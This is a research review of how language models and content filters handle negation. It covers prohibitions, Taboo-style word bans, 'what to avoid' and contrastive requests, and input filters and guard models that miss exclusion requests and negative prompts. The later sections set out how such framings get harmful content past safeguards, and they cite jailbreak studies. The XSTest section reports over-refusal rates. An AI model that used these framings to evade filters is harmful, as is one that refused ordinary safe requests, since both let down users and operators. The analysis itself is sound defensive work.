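In a psychology experiment, people told not to think of a white bear found it hard to think of anything else. Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, looked for a similar effect in nine open models. They told each model not to mention a word, added up to 1,024 tokens of other text, and measured the word's probability. In most models, the forbidden word was more likely soon after the instruction than after a long stretch of other text, though GPT-OSS-20B showed little or no difference.

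That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prohibition, because any recently mentioned word may be more likely to appear again, whether or not the prompt forbids it. A fairer test would compare prompts that forbid the word, prompts that request it and prompts that don't mention it.

In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect each of 17 concepts in a model's internal activations. A concept was easiest to detect when the prompt requested it, somewhat harder when the prompt forbade it, and much harder when the prompt did not mention it. Negated image prompts produced the same order in the finished pictures.

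The language model's text, however, did not follow this order. Llama 3.1 named the concept in 48% of outputs when the prompt requested it, 10% when the prompt did not mention it and none when the prompt forbade it. The researchers excluded outputs that named the forbidden concept from their analyses of suppression, which may partly explain the zero. The text was still slightly closer in meaning to the concept when the prompt forbade it than when the prompt did not mention it.

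Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, shows when a prohibition is likely to fail. Rana gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts that each had one obvious single-word answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France, and told the model not to use that word. The strongest predictor was P₀, the probability of the word without the prohibition. A fitted curve describes the relationship:

p(violation) = σ(−2.95 + 2.76·P₀)

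The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The curve gives a violation rate of about 5% for a word the model would almost never have used and 45% for one it would certainly have used. The measured rates were 5% when P₀ was below 0.2 and 44% when it was at least 0.8. Individual prompts varied widely around the curve.

Naming the word sometimes made it more likely. Its probability rose in 27% of the prompts where the prohibition failed, compared with 13% of those where it succeeded. The effect was clearest in 62 prompts with a low P₀, where the model would rarely have used the word but did so after the instruction named it. But Rana's figures imply that the word became more likely in only about 16% of all prompts, and the measure counts even tiny increases.

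In most failures, the instruction simply didn't lower the word's probability enough. When P₀ was at least 0.8, the instruction lowered the probability by 0.90 on average in successful cases and by 0.19 in failures. Some of this gap follows from how Rana defined failure. Rana traces the difference to the last six of the model's 28 layers, where the feed-forward networks promoted the word more strongly in failures and attention opposed it less.

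The model's attention to the forbidden word exceeded its attention to "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes, so this pattern cannot explain why a prohibition fails. Rana suggests forbidding a category or stating the rule positively so that the instruction doesn't have to name the word, but has not tested either.

### Word bans in a game of Taboo

The game of Taboo is an easier test. A player describes a word for someone else to guess, without using certain related words. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) tested two open models on 194 Italian cards. When the models were not told which words were forbidden, only 25% to 34% of their descriptions followed the rules.

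The researchers then tried several ways of enforcing the ban. They listed the forbidden words in the prompt and told the model to avoid related forms too. They also used two kinds of constrained decoding, in which software restricts the words a model can produce. One blocks tokens that match the forbidden words before generation begins. The other checks each finished word and, if it is forbidden, goes back and makes the model choose again.

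| Model | Ban in the prompt | Tokens blocked in advance | Words checked during writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 91.2% | 98.5% | 96.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B with reasoning | 97.4% | 92.3% | 87.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B without reasoning | 72.2% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Constrained decoding improved two of the three configurations but made GPT-OSS-20B with reasoning worse. Most of the remaining failures under constrained decoding occurred because a model used the target word itself, which breaks the rules of Taboo. The prompt did not include this rule, and the software did not block the word. Reasoning raised compliance with the written ban by 25 percentage points.

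These results are much better than Rana's for obvious answers, probably because the task is less restrictive. A model limited to one word has few ways to answer a question about the capital of France without "Paris", while a model playing Taboo can describe the target in many ways, using up to 30 words. The studies also used different models and languages, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the task.

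Banning the words did not remove the meaning, which the descriptions are meant to convey. When Gemma both wrote and judged the descriptions, the target was among its ten most likely guesses for 11% of descriptions written with the ban in the prompt and 17% of those written with the word-by-word check. Candussio and colleagues suggest that blocking the obvious words pushes a model towards more precise paraphrases. They also tried suppressing the concepts inside the model without mentioning the ban. Only 56% of those descriptions followed the rules, but the target was among the top ten guesses for 21% of them. These guessing rates are low and count only the first token of the target word, but they don't suggest that stricter enforcement hides the meaning.

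### How the wording of an exclusion matters

People can phrase the same requirement as an exclusion in many ways, and models respond to them differently. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, asked models for answers of an exact length and varied only the wording of the instruction. A program counted the words, so scoring required no judgement. The results below cover eleven models, and N is the required number of words.

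| Instruction | Answers of the right length |
|---|---|
| "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" | 50.1% |
| "Answer using exactly N words" | 49.5% |
| "Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words" | 46.9% |
| "Never use more or fewer than N words" | 40.8% |
| "Do not use more or fewer than N words" | 39.0% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N" | 28.9% |

Negative wording is not the whole problem, since the double negatives do well. The three best instructions all contain the phrase "exactly N words", so the models may be responding to that familiar phrase regardless of the words around it. The study did not test this directly.

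The paper also tested whether affirmative instructions can lower compliance in the same way. Across nine models, compliance was 54.9% for the plain affirmative instruction and 33.8% for the worst-performing "avoid" version. An affirmative sentence with the number at the end scored 36.7%, so rewording without any negation reproduced most of the drop. When a prohibition works badly, the negation therefore may not be the cause.

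A requirement that conflicts with a model's habits is also harder to follow. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) found that compliance was 9.3 percentage points lower for rules that went against the model's usual way of writing code. The paper suggests that "use X" is easier to follow than "do not use Y" because the prohibition requires suppressing a habit, which fits Rana's results.

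Prohibitions can also weaken during long conversations. Gamage (2026), *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, found that three of four models gradually stopped following harmless formatting bans but kept following requirements, and that restating the rules restored compliance.

### What carries over to safety rules

None of these studies measures how often negation leads a model to produce prohibited content. They test models on capital cities, word games, formatting rules and hypothetical dilemmas, and much of the work on mechanisms uses models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. Elkins and Chun warn that they tested the views models express, not whether models obey instructions.

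The results apply most directly to rules that an operator writes into a prompt, because these are the same kind of instruction as "Do not use the word Paris". Such a rule probably fails most often when the model is already inclined to produce the forbidden output. A user who asks for that output creates this inclination, so the rule may be weakest against the requests it is meant to block. These experiments do not test refusals that a model learned in training, which do not depend on one sentence in the prompt.

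The Taboo results also suggest that banning words is a poor way to enforce a content policy. If the operator of the imaginary platform stops its assistant from using "empty", "bare" and "clear", the assistant can still explain how to empty a table. Checking the meaning of the answer would catch this, but a language model doing the checking may have its own weaknesses. When Elkins and Chun had GPT-4o-mini classify the dilemma responses, it matched the human labels 81% of the time but never used the categories for uncertain or refused answers. A moderation system built this way would label every unclear case as either allowed or prohibited.

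Better comprehension would fix only some of these problems. Elimination phrasing can work even on a model that understands "avoid" perfectly.

An operator could measure how much negation matters for safety by writing the same policy as a prohibition and as a positive requirement, sending the same test requests under each version, and comparing how many violating answers reach the user. The wording study suggests keeping the two versions similar in length and word order, because differences in either could be mistaken for an effect of "not".

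## Asking what to avoid and asking for contrasts

A model that interprets every "not" correctly can still give a user prohibited content in the form of a warning. If a visitor to a small town asks a chat assistant which restaurants to avoid, and the assistant names the three worst, it has also answered the question "Which restaurants here are bad?"

Elimination phrasing relies on this overlap. How much the answer gives away depends on the subject and on how detailed the warning is.

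### When a warning is as informative as an instruction

Suppose the town has 12 restaurants, each either good or bad. There are 2¹², or 4,096, ways to sort them. A complete list of either the bad restaurants or the good ones rules out all but one of these. Anyone with one list and a map of the town can write out the other, so the two lists contain the same information.

The match is exact only because the visitor knows all the options, there are two categories and the list is complete. If the assistant names three restaurants to avoid but others may also be bad, the remaining nine could still be sorted into good and bad in 512 ways, and the visitor can't be sure of a good dinner. But the three names are enough for someone who wants a bad dinner.

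Many questions are about causing or preventing something, and then the overlap depends on how the thing comes about. Some outcomes follow from any one of several mistakes:

ruined loaf = dead yeast OR scalding water OR no time to rise

A baker has to avoid all of these, so useful advice must mention them all. Any one of them can ruin a loaf, so in this case the warning is nearly identical to instructions for ruining one.

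Other outcomes require several things to happen together. On the imaginary platform, the chat assistant may not explain how to empty a table. For a table laid with plates, cutlery and flowers:

empty table = plates gone AND cutlery gone AND flowers gone

A host can prevent this by keeping just one of the three in place. "Leave the flowers where they are" therefore tells the host all they need to know, but it helps very little if someone wants to clear the table.

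Elimination phrasing should therefore reveal less about an outcome the more steps it takes to cause. This is mildly reassuring, since some of the most dangerous activities take many difficult steps. But an assistant may go beyond the shortest sufficient answer, and a thorough one might go through every object that someone could remove from the table.

### Recognising something takes less detail than doing it

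Suppose a host asks the platform's assistant how to stop guests from clearing the table too early. It could give either of these answers:

- "Watch for anyone who stacks plates or collects glasses before dessert, and ask them to sit down."
- "Watch for anyone who scrapes the leftovers onto one plate, stacks the rest with the largest at the bottom, carries the glasses out on a tray and folds the cloth in from the corners to trap the crumbs."

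Either warning would help the host notice the problem in time, but the longer one is also a usable procedure for emptying a table. One can test whether a detail belongs in a warning by removing it and checking whether the host could still recognise what was happening. The host doesn't need to know the order of the plates in the stack, so that detail is useful only to someone who wants to clear the table.

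OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, draws a similar line on a more serious subject. It says a model should refuse to give tips for getting away with shoplifting but should answer a shopkeeper who asks which methods to look out for. The approved answer lists common methods without detailed instructions. For any information with both harmful and legitimate uses, OpenAI wants models to give neutral facts without step-by-step instructions or calculations that could increase the risk. Safe-completion training, which rewards a model for being as helpful as policy allows, has the same aim.

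OpenAI acknowledges that some readers will still misuse the shopkeeper's list. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) used the same example and commented that this is "the nature of knowledge at times". By 2025 the company was calling the situation "not ideal", but it considered it impractical to withhold all knowledge that might have a negative use. It treats such cases as misuse by the person, whose account it can act against. Developers that publish a model's weights lack this remedy, because people can run the model without an account.

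OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a reorganised Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared it with the old version and found it "philosophically and practically similar".

The 2025 version also treats prohibited content written backwards, in cipher or in another language as the content itself. The shopkeeper's list of things to avoid is different because reversing it gives a reader only the names of some methods, not the full text that could be recovered from backwards writing. By the same reasoning, a warning detailed enough to follow would be an instruction in disguise.

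An acceptable purpose is not enough to justify an answer. In OpenAI's example, a user wants to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim. The model should refuse, but offer other help with the claim. Unlike the shopkeeper, who only needs to recognise the forbidden activity, this user needs to carry it out.

Sometimes, though, protection does require the full detail. A security company may want realistic phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or money, to train classifiers that protect its customers. A description of phishing would not replace the emails, because a good training example has to resemble an email that would fool somebody. OpenAI used this case in 2024 to show how the same request can be helpful or harmful.

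### Contrastive instructions

Teachers and writers of style guides often show an unacceptable version beside an acceptable one, so a request for both can look ordinary. For example, a hotel training its reception staff might ask an assistant for a polite letter of complaint and a rude one for comparison.

The polite letter makes the rude one look like an illustration, but the user can delete the polite letter and send the rude one unchanged.

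The amount of detail matters here too. The assistant could explain that a rude letter insults the staff and makes threats, and perhaps quote one mild sentence, without writing a whole letter. That would be enough for a receptionist who only has to decide which letters to pass to a manager, but not for an actor who will play the angry guest in a training exercise.

This option is less useful when the user asks for a picture. If the platform's image generator makes a picture of a laid table beside an empty one, the half showing the empty table is still forbidden. The same policy might allow a written description of an empty table, but that may not be enough for a user who needs to see the difference.

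### Two studies of framing

Most direct evidence on these requests comes from research on defeating safeguards. *BAIT* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that models generally produced harmful content more often when asked about prevention than when asked directly for the relevant knowledge. *Turning Logic Against Itself* (Sachdeva, Hazra and Gurevych, 2025) found contrastive questions effective against several families of models, with a success rate of about 44%.

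The 44% is not a reliable general rate. It comes from the paper's abstract, while the detailed results for five models average 57% and range from 26% to 86% across models and question sets. The abstract's figure may cover more models. The study tested 150 harmful requests on Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Phi-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, all from 2024 or earlier. The open models ran without the safety instructions that an operator might add.

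Sachdeva and colleagues counted an answer as harmful only if both GPT-4 and one of the researchers judged it harmful. They also reported that GPT-4 had difficulty grading the harmfulness of answers that mixed safe and unsafe material, which contrastive instructions tend to produce.

The study by Luo and colleagues is more recent, but its newest models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2, are from 2025. Three of the eight models were small open ones. GPT-5 judged all the answers, including its own. The researchers compared whole conversations, so their result doesn't isolate the effect of a single question about what to avoid. They conjecture that protective wording provokes fewer refusals because it appears to agree with the model's safety aims.

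Both studies started with harmful goals and looked for ways to achieve them, so they can't show how often an ordinary question about safety leads to an answer with too much detail. They do give some reason to think that whether models up to 2025 answered a request depended partly on how it was framed.

### Questions that deserve an answer

An operator could block all such questions, but this would also do harm. Parents ask which household products are dangerous to mix. Content moderators have to know what to remove. Harm reduction, which aims to make a risky activity less dangerous for people who will do it anyway, consists largely of advice about what to avoid.

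The household products example comes from Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. Like the ruined loaf, this danger can arise in several ways, so a useful warning has to name the combinations. Anthropic considers it probably fine for Claude to say which chemicals people shouldn't combine at home and why. It wants Claude to be more hesitant when someone asks for detailed, step-by-step instructions for making dangerous gases.

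Anthropic recommends imagining that 1,000 people send the same message. Claude can't tell them apart, so its answer works as a policy towards all of them. Most people who ask about household chemicals are probably curious or careful, and the few who mean harm gain little from facts that are easy to find.

A simple inequality, which is not Anthropic's own, makes the trade-off explicit. If m of the 1,000 people mean harm, answering does more good than damage when:

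(1,000 − m) × b > m × h

Here b is the benefit to each well-meaning person and h is the extra harm that each of the others can do with the answer. If m is 10, answering is worthwhile as long as h is less than 99 times b. Detail beyond what people need to recognise the danger raises h and leaves b about the same. If the facts are already easy to find, h is small.

However, m is not fixed, because people with bad intentions will start to use protective wording if they learn that it gets fuller answers. OpenAI makes a similar point about political persuasion. Its model should not tailor its arguments to a user who describes himself and asks it to change his mind, because anyone could pose as the person they wanted to manipulate. It is therefore safer to choose a level of detail that would be tolerable even if many of the people asking were lying. For the most serious subjects there may be no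 such level, and Anthropic says that Claude should decline some tasks even if only one person in a million would misuse its help.

### Paired safe and unsafe questions

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests models for over-refusal. It contains 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, and 200 unsafe counterparts made by slightly editing the safe questions. For example, "kill a Python process", which means stopping a computer program, becomes "kill a person". A good model should answer the safe questions and refuse the unsafe ones.

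| Model | Safe questions refused outright | Unsafe questions refused outright |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 with its original system prompt | 38% | 99.5% |
| Llama 2 without a system prompt | 14% | 97.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.8% | 23.5% |
| Mistral 7B with a safety prompt | 9.6% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 97.5% |

Röttger and colleagues attribute the unnecessary refusals to lexical overfitting, in which a model reacts to words such as "kill" instead of the meaning of the whole question. Llama 2 often identified a question as being about a video game and still refused to answer. Adding a safety prompt to Mistral made it refuse far more unsafe questions, but also more safe ones. The researchers don't regard the two kinds of error as equally serious, and accept that a large gain in safety may justify some over-refusal. These models are now old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

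None of the ten types of safe question in XSTest deals specifically with exclusion, and its method would need some changes to test it. XSTest can just count refusals because stopping a program and killing a person require entirely different answers. But the answers to the two shoplifting questions overlap. A model could correctly refuse the thief and answer the shopkeeper, yet still give the shopkeeper enough detail to shoplift, so a test of elimination phrasing has to score what the answer contains.

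### Use and mention

Moderation systems face a related problem when people quote harmful words to oppose them, as they often do in replies to hate speech and misinformation. Philosophers distinguish using a word from mentioning it. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word, while "'Bananas' has seven letters" mentions it. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models recognise this difference in such replies.

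GPT-4, the best model overall in the test, mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate speech and 23% of the replies to misinformation. When asked to flag harmful text, it wrongly flagged 8.9% of the replies to hate speech and 10.2% of the replies to misinformation. It wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies where it had also confused use with mention, compared with 4.5% of the others. Quotation marks should signal a mention, but GPT-4 flagged replies to misinformation more often when they contained quotation marks (25%) than when they did not (9.8%).

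Gligorić and colleagues then explained the distinction in the prompt, gave examples and told the model to reason step by step. The share of replies wrongly flagged fell to 1.6% for hate speech and 4.2% for misinformation, while GPT-4's detection of harmful statements dropped by less than three percentage points in each case. They tried this prompt only on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but the gain was large for a change that required no retraining.

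The distinction between use and mention is less helpful when the information itself is harmful. A false claim about vaccines does its damage when someone asserts it, so a reply that quotes the claim and rejects it is usually harmless. But a procedure works whether or not the writer approves of it, so a critic who writes "Never follow this recipe" and then prints it in full has still published it. Gligorić and colleagues warn that people can use mention to hide what they intend. A filter that allowed every mention would also allow the unacceptable half of a contrastive answer.

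## Why input filters miss requests made by exclusion

An input filter runs before the model generates any output, so it can check only the user's words and any uploaded images. In an exclusion request, every word can be acceptable.

### Four kinds of filter

The simplest filter searches a prompt for words on a list. The *Guide to Handling Not Safe for Work Image Generation (NSFW)*, from the image platform Leonardo.Ai, shows an error message that names the word responsible for a block. The platform's *Frequently asked questions* page says that certain combinations of words may also activate the filter.

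An embedding filter tries to compare meanings. It turns the prompt into a vector p and measures how closely it points in the same direction as the vector c for a forbidden concept:

similarity = (p · c) / (‖p‖ ‖c‖)

An embedding filter blocks a prompt if the similarity between its vector and a prohibited concept's vector exceeds a threshold. Latent Guard, compared with other methods in *Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), is a filter of this general type. Such a filter may catch "a dining table with nothing on it", which a word list misses. But the word "no" barely changes the vectors that CLIP and similar text encoders produce, so "a dining table with no plates, cutlery or food" may get nearly the same vector as a table laid for dinner. Lowering the threshold enough to catch that prompt would also block prompts for ordinary dinner tables.

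A trained classifier learns from labelled examples and gives each new text a score for one or more kinds of harm. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide describes a model that classifies both text and images. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) presents LeanGuard, a small text classifier that processes the whole text at once, condenses it into one vector, and uses that vector to predict whether the request is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether the model refused. A classifier like this can learn that a combination of harmless words is forbidden, but it needs training examples that resemble the combination.

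A language-model judge reads the request and a written policy, then gives a verdict. Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, tried three sets of instructions for such judges. The shortest lists ten kinds of violation and requires an answer of 0 or 1. A longer one defines each kind and gives examples, and the longest adds steps for the judge to follow before deciding: analyse the request, look for violations and consider the context. A judge can apply a rule for which it has no examples, so it has the best chance of working out what remains on a table once everything else is gone. It can still misread a negation, and it can't consider text the operator doesn't send it.

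| Filter | What it reads | What it computes | How an exclusion gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | Individual words, sometimes combinations | Whether any are on the list | "A dining table with nothing on it" contains no listed word |
| Embedding similarity | A vector for the whole prompt | Closeness to "an empty table" | "A dining table with no plates" stays close to a laid table |
| Trained classifier | The text, sometimes with images | A harm score based on labelled examples | Few examples show a request that is forbidden for what it leaves out |
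| Language-model judge | The text and a written policy | A verdict, sometimes with reasons | The judge sees "a dining table" but not the negative prompt |

An input filter may miss a request made by exclusion for four reasons. It may never receive the exclusion, or it may receive it but ignore whether a term is affirmed or negated. It may also judge words or fields one at a time when the harm lies in their combination, or its developers may have trained it mostly on affirmative requests. Midjourney's documentation confirms that its filter judges excluded words separately, and published tests show older text classifiers ignoring the distinction between affirmed and negated terms. Unread exclusions and one-sided training data are reasonable inferences.

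### Whether filters read the negative prompt

Suppose a user enters "a dining table" as the prompt and "plates, cutlery, food, flowers" as the negative prompt. If the filter receives only the prompt, even a perfectly accurate filter will find nothing wrong with it.

Google Cloud's sample request for its Imagen model puts the prompt in a block called "instances" and the negative prompt in a block called "parameters", beside settings such as the number of images. A developer could easily pass only the first block to a filter, which would then miss the exclusions in the negative prompt.

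Providers say little about whether they screen negative prompts. Google's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen* says that text prompts go through safety filters for categories such as violence and hate. Developers can also request safety scores for the text, and Google returns those "of the positive prompt". It does not say whether it screens the negative prompt. It may do so without returning the scores, since it also withholds scores from some internal filters. Google's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings* explains how to adjust the filter thresholds but doesn't mention negative prompts.

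AWS's *Amazon Nova Canvas* (2025) does not make clear whether the input filter checks both the positive and negative text fields or only the positive one. AWS says that it filters "the prompt" before generation and applies further filters to the image, but it uses "prompt" in more than one way. Its limit of 1,024 characters for text prompts covers both fields together, while its list of settings treats the prompt as the text that guides the image and negative text as a separate option.

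AWS also sells guardrails that developers can attach to image generators from other companies. AWS's *Block harmful images with content filters* says that these guardrails check input and output text and images, but does not mention negative prompts. According to the same page, the check for attempts to bypass safeguards works only if the developer has tagged the user's input. Developers can also submit text for checking without running a generator, so they could check the negative prompt this way.

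None of this shows that Google or AWS fails to screen negative prompts, because both may screen them and prefer not to publish the details. An operator can check whether its own service screens them by recording exactly which text reaches the filter.

### Judging excluded words separately

Midjourney is the clearest public example of a provider that does moderate exclusions. Its filter checks each excluded word separately, so "--no modern clothing" can trigger a warning.

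The filter must be reading the field to react at all. It also appears to distinguish exclusion from inclusion, since the word "clothing" is unobjectionable and only excluding it is suspicious. Midjourney advises users to describe the clothing they want in the main prompt, which avoids the warning but requires them to work around the filter.

A filter that checks each word separately can also let a forbidden request through. On the imaginary platform, suppose a dining table normally comes with plates, cutlery, food and flowers. A user can exclude any combination of these, which gives 2⁴, or 16, possible lists. Only the list with all four produces the forbidden empty table. The filter will allow that list unless it bans at least one of the four words. If it bans "plates", it will block 8 of the 16 lists, including 7 that would have left something on the table.

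A filter that reads the exclusion list as a whole could block a forbidden list and allow the others. It would also have to read the main prompt, because excluding plates, cutlery, food and flowers from "a mountain lake" does nothing. An operator couldn't write a rule for every case, since 20 objects give more than a million possible lists, so the filter has to estimate what the finished picture would show. Of the four kinds of filter, a language-model judge that sees both fields is best suited to this, while a filter on the finished image doesn't need to estimate.

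### How hate speech classifiers responded to negation

The most direct evidence that text classifiers ignore polarity comes from *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a set of short English sentences built to find specific weaknesses in hate speech detection. The researchers chose what to test by reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 staff at organisations that work on online hate. Five trained annotators judged each sentence, and the researchers dropped any on which fewer than four agreed with the intended label, leaving 3,728 sentences in 29 tests.

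Two of the tests concern negation. One contains 140 hateful sentences that negate something positive, such as a claim that a certain group's lives "do not matter". The other contains 133 harmless sentences that negate something hateful, such as a statement that nobody in the group deserves to die. Röttger and colleagues ran four classifiers. Two were versions of BERT, an early language model, trained on different collections of labelled tweets, and two were commercial products, Google Jigsaw's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja.

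The table gives the share of sentences that each classifier flagged as hateful. An ideal classifier would flag 100% in the first row and none in the others.

| Type of sentence | BERT, Davidson data | BERT, Founta data | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful, negating something positive | 85.0% | 60.7% | 96.4% | 2.9% |
| Harmless, negating something hateful | 87.2% | 88.0% | 96.2% | 3.8% |
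| Harmless, praising a group | 78.3% | 47.1% | 46.0% | 0.0% |

Perspective, SiftNinja and one of the BERT models each flagged nearly the same share of hateful and harmless negated sentences. The other BERT model flagged the harmless ones more often than the hateful ones. SiftNinja's low rates in the harmless rows are not evidence of accuracy, because it caught only 9.0% of the hateful sentences in the whole set. The sentences in the two negation tests are not exact counterparts, but the results strongly suggest that these classifiers reacted to the words in a sentence without processing its meaning.

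A filter that ignores negation can block an acceptable request, such as "a busy restaurant with no empty tables", or allow a prohibited one, such as "a dining table with no plates or cutlery". HateCheck mainly shows the first error. Three of the classifiers caught most of the hateful sentences built from positive words, but the mention of a protected group may have helped them, and a request for a table without plates has no such clue. The BERT model trained on the Davidson data flagged 78.3% of even the sentences that praised a protected group.

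Röttger and colleagues say that failures like these could come from gaps in the training data or from a limitation of the model itself. They think the data is the more likely cause, partly because the two BERT models have the same architecture but perform differently on many tests. On harmless negated sentences, however, the two models perform almost identically, so the comparison doesn't identify the cause of that failure. They expected that training on more negated examples would help, but did not test this.

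Moderation filters may learn mostly from affirmative requests, but this is still an inference. It has some support from research on image captions, which rarely mention what is absent, and CLIP improved when researchers added captions that do. A developer could test the inference directly by counting the exclusion requests in a filter's training data, then training a second version with more of them.

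### Guard models and paraphrases

Operators now often use guard models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested whether six guard models would label a text the same way after it was reworded without changing its meaning. They used a larger and a smaller version of each of Llama Guard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma.

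The researchers collected a language model's responses to prompts from a dataset about toxic language. They had a small model paraphrase each response and discard any paraphrase that changed the meaning. Each guard model scored every version from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), with 0.5 as the boundary. The researchers counted how often a guard model gave at least one paraphrase a different verdict from the original.

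| Guard model's score for the original | Share with at least one changed verdict, across the six models |
|---|---|
| Confidently unsafe (0.25 or less) | 36% to 75% |
| Uncertain (between 0.25 and 0.75) | 24% to 83% |
| Confidently safe (0.75 or more) | 0.06% to 0.80% |

Rewording rarely made a safe response look unsafe, but it often made an unsafe one look safe, which is more dangerous. The rates look worse than they are, though, because a set of paraphrases counts if even one of them changes the verdict. If each paraphrase had an independent 10% chance of doing so, a set of ten would count 65% of the time. Several of the rates for confidently unsafe responses are also round numbers, such as 50%, 60% and 75%, which suggests that the guards gave few responses that rating.

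In one example, a guard scored the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" at 0.98 but another refusal, "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations", at 0.41. The most likely reason for the lower score is the word "unsafe", which the speaker uses only to decline, so this looks like the same weakness that HateCheck found.

Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guards to be consistent, by penalising the average distance between the score pᵢ of each of n paraphrases and a shared target p̂:

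loss = (1/n) Σ |pᵢ − p̂|

Using the mean score as the target lowered the guards' accuracy and made them more consistent partly by making them call nearly everything safe. The researchers instead adjusted the target according to the spread of the scores, so that if a few paraphrases looked much safer than the rest, the target stayed near the less safe majority. This reduced the average rate of changed verdicts by 45% to 81%, and accuracy on a separate safety test rose for five of the six guards.

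The improvement carried over only partly to styles that the guards had not seen in training, such as legal language and pirate talk. For the larger Llama Guard, the share of verdicts that changed fell from 58% to 37% among confidently unsafe responses but rose from 6% to 10% among confidently safe ones. For the larger Granite Guardian, it fell from 20% to 17% among confidently unsafe responses and rose from 19% to 27% among confidently safe ones.

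This study paraphrased a model's responses, not users' requests, and did not test exclusions. It is still relevant because some exclusion requests are paraphrases of affirmative ones. "A table with nothing on it" means the same as "an empty table", and a guard that classifies ordinary rewordings inconsistently is unlikely to treat those two alike. Consistency training on such pairs might help. It would not suit elimination phrasing, because a question about what to avoid is not a paraphrase of a request for instructions, and a guard trained to treat them alike would block legitimate warnings.

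### Missed requests, false alarms and delay

Kumar and colleagues compared commercial filters, small classifiers and language-model judges on two sets of prompts. The first set contained hostile prompts, some direct and others disguised by paraphrase, hypothetical framing or encoding. The second contained acceptable prompts, including many that only look harmful. The paper's formulas describe filters on a model's output, but its instructions to the judges are about user requests, so the results are relevant to input filters.

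The selection below gives F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, on a collection of hostile prompts (WildJailbreak) and a collection of harmless prompts that look harmful (PHTest). The times are averages from the tests with hostile prompts.

| Filter | Hostile prompts | Harmless look-alikes | Seconds per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Content Safety | 0.162 | 1.000 | 0.07 |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 0.608 | 0.896 | 0.28 |
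| Llama Guard | 0.636 | 0.971 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4o, short instructions | 0.819 | 0.975 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o, detailed instructions | 0.909 | 0.962 | 1.47 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with reasoning | 0.895 | 0.857 | 8.59 |

Azure's filter never flagged a harmless prompt that resembled a harmful one, but it missed most of the hostile prompts. Detailed instructions made GPT-4o better at catching hostile prompts and slightly worse at allowing harmless ones. Kumar and colleagues conclude that any gain in safety reduces usefulness or speed. This claim is too strong as a comparison between products, since GPT-4o with short instructions beat Llama Guard on both collections of prompts at a similar speed. It holds better when an operator makes a single filter stricter.

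The F1 scores also make false alarms look rarer than they are. If a collection contains only harmless prompts, a filter that blocks a quarter of them still scores 0.857, which is Claude's score in the table. The models are from 2025 or earlier. The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, whose own filter did well in the comparison. They give no separate results for exclusion requests.

Longer reasoning did not reliably help. Given detailed instructions, Claude scored higher on the hostile prompts without reasoning steps (0.927) than with them. Na also found no benefit from reasoning in a more controlled experiment, which compared two guards built on the same small Llama model. The guard trained to reason before its verdict had an average F1 score of 81.35 out of 100, and the guard trained to give only the verdict had 81.42. When Na made a reasoning guard regenerate its reasoning, the verdict changed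 for only about 5% of inputs, which suggests that the verdict was usually fixed before the reasoning began.

Na expects reasoning to be more useful where a policy requires several steps or combines several rules. Exclusion may be such a case, because the judge must subtract the negative prompt from the scene before it can apply the policy. Standard safety benchmarks contain few problems of this kind, if any, so they may understate how much reasoning could help a judge here.

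### The cost of false alarms when harm is rare

Even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms if few requests are harmful. Suppose a service receives one million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

- True alarms: 1,000 × 0.95 = 950
- False alarms: 999,000 × 0.01 = 9,990

Only 8.7% of the flagged requests are harmful. At one minute each, a human reviewer would need about 182 hours to check every flagged request.

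If extending the filter to exclusions doubles the false-alarm rate to 2%, the filter produces 19,980 false alarms. Even if it also catches the 50 harmful requests it used to miss, only 4.8% of flagged requests are harmful, and the filter produces about 200 more false alarms for each additional harmful request it catches. Reviewing the flagged requests takes about 350 hours.

The invented filter performs well by current standards. Na measured the share of harmful texts that two guards caught when they wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones. LeanGuard caught 44.8%, and the reasoning guard caught 10.1%. In the example, they would catch 448 and 101 harmful requests, with the same 9,990 false alarms. These guards may do better in practice, because ordinary requests are probably easier to classify than benchmark examples.

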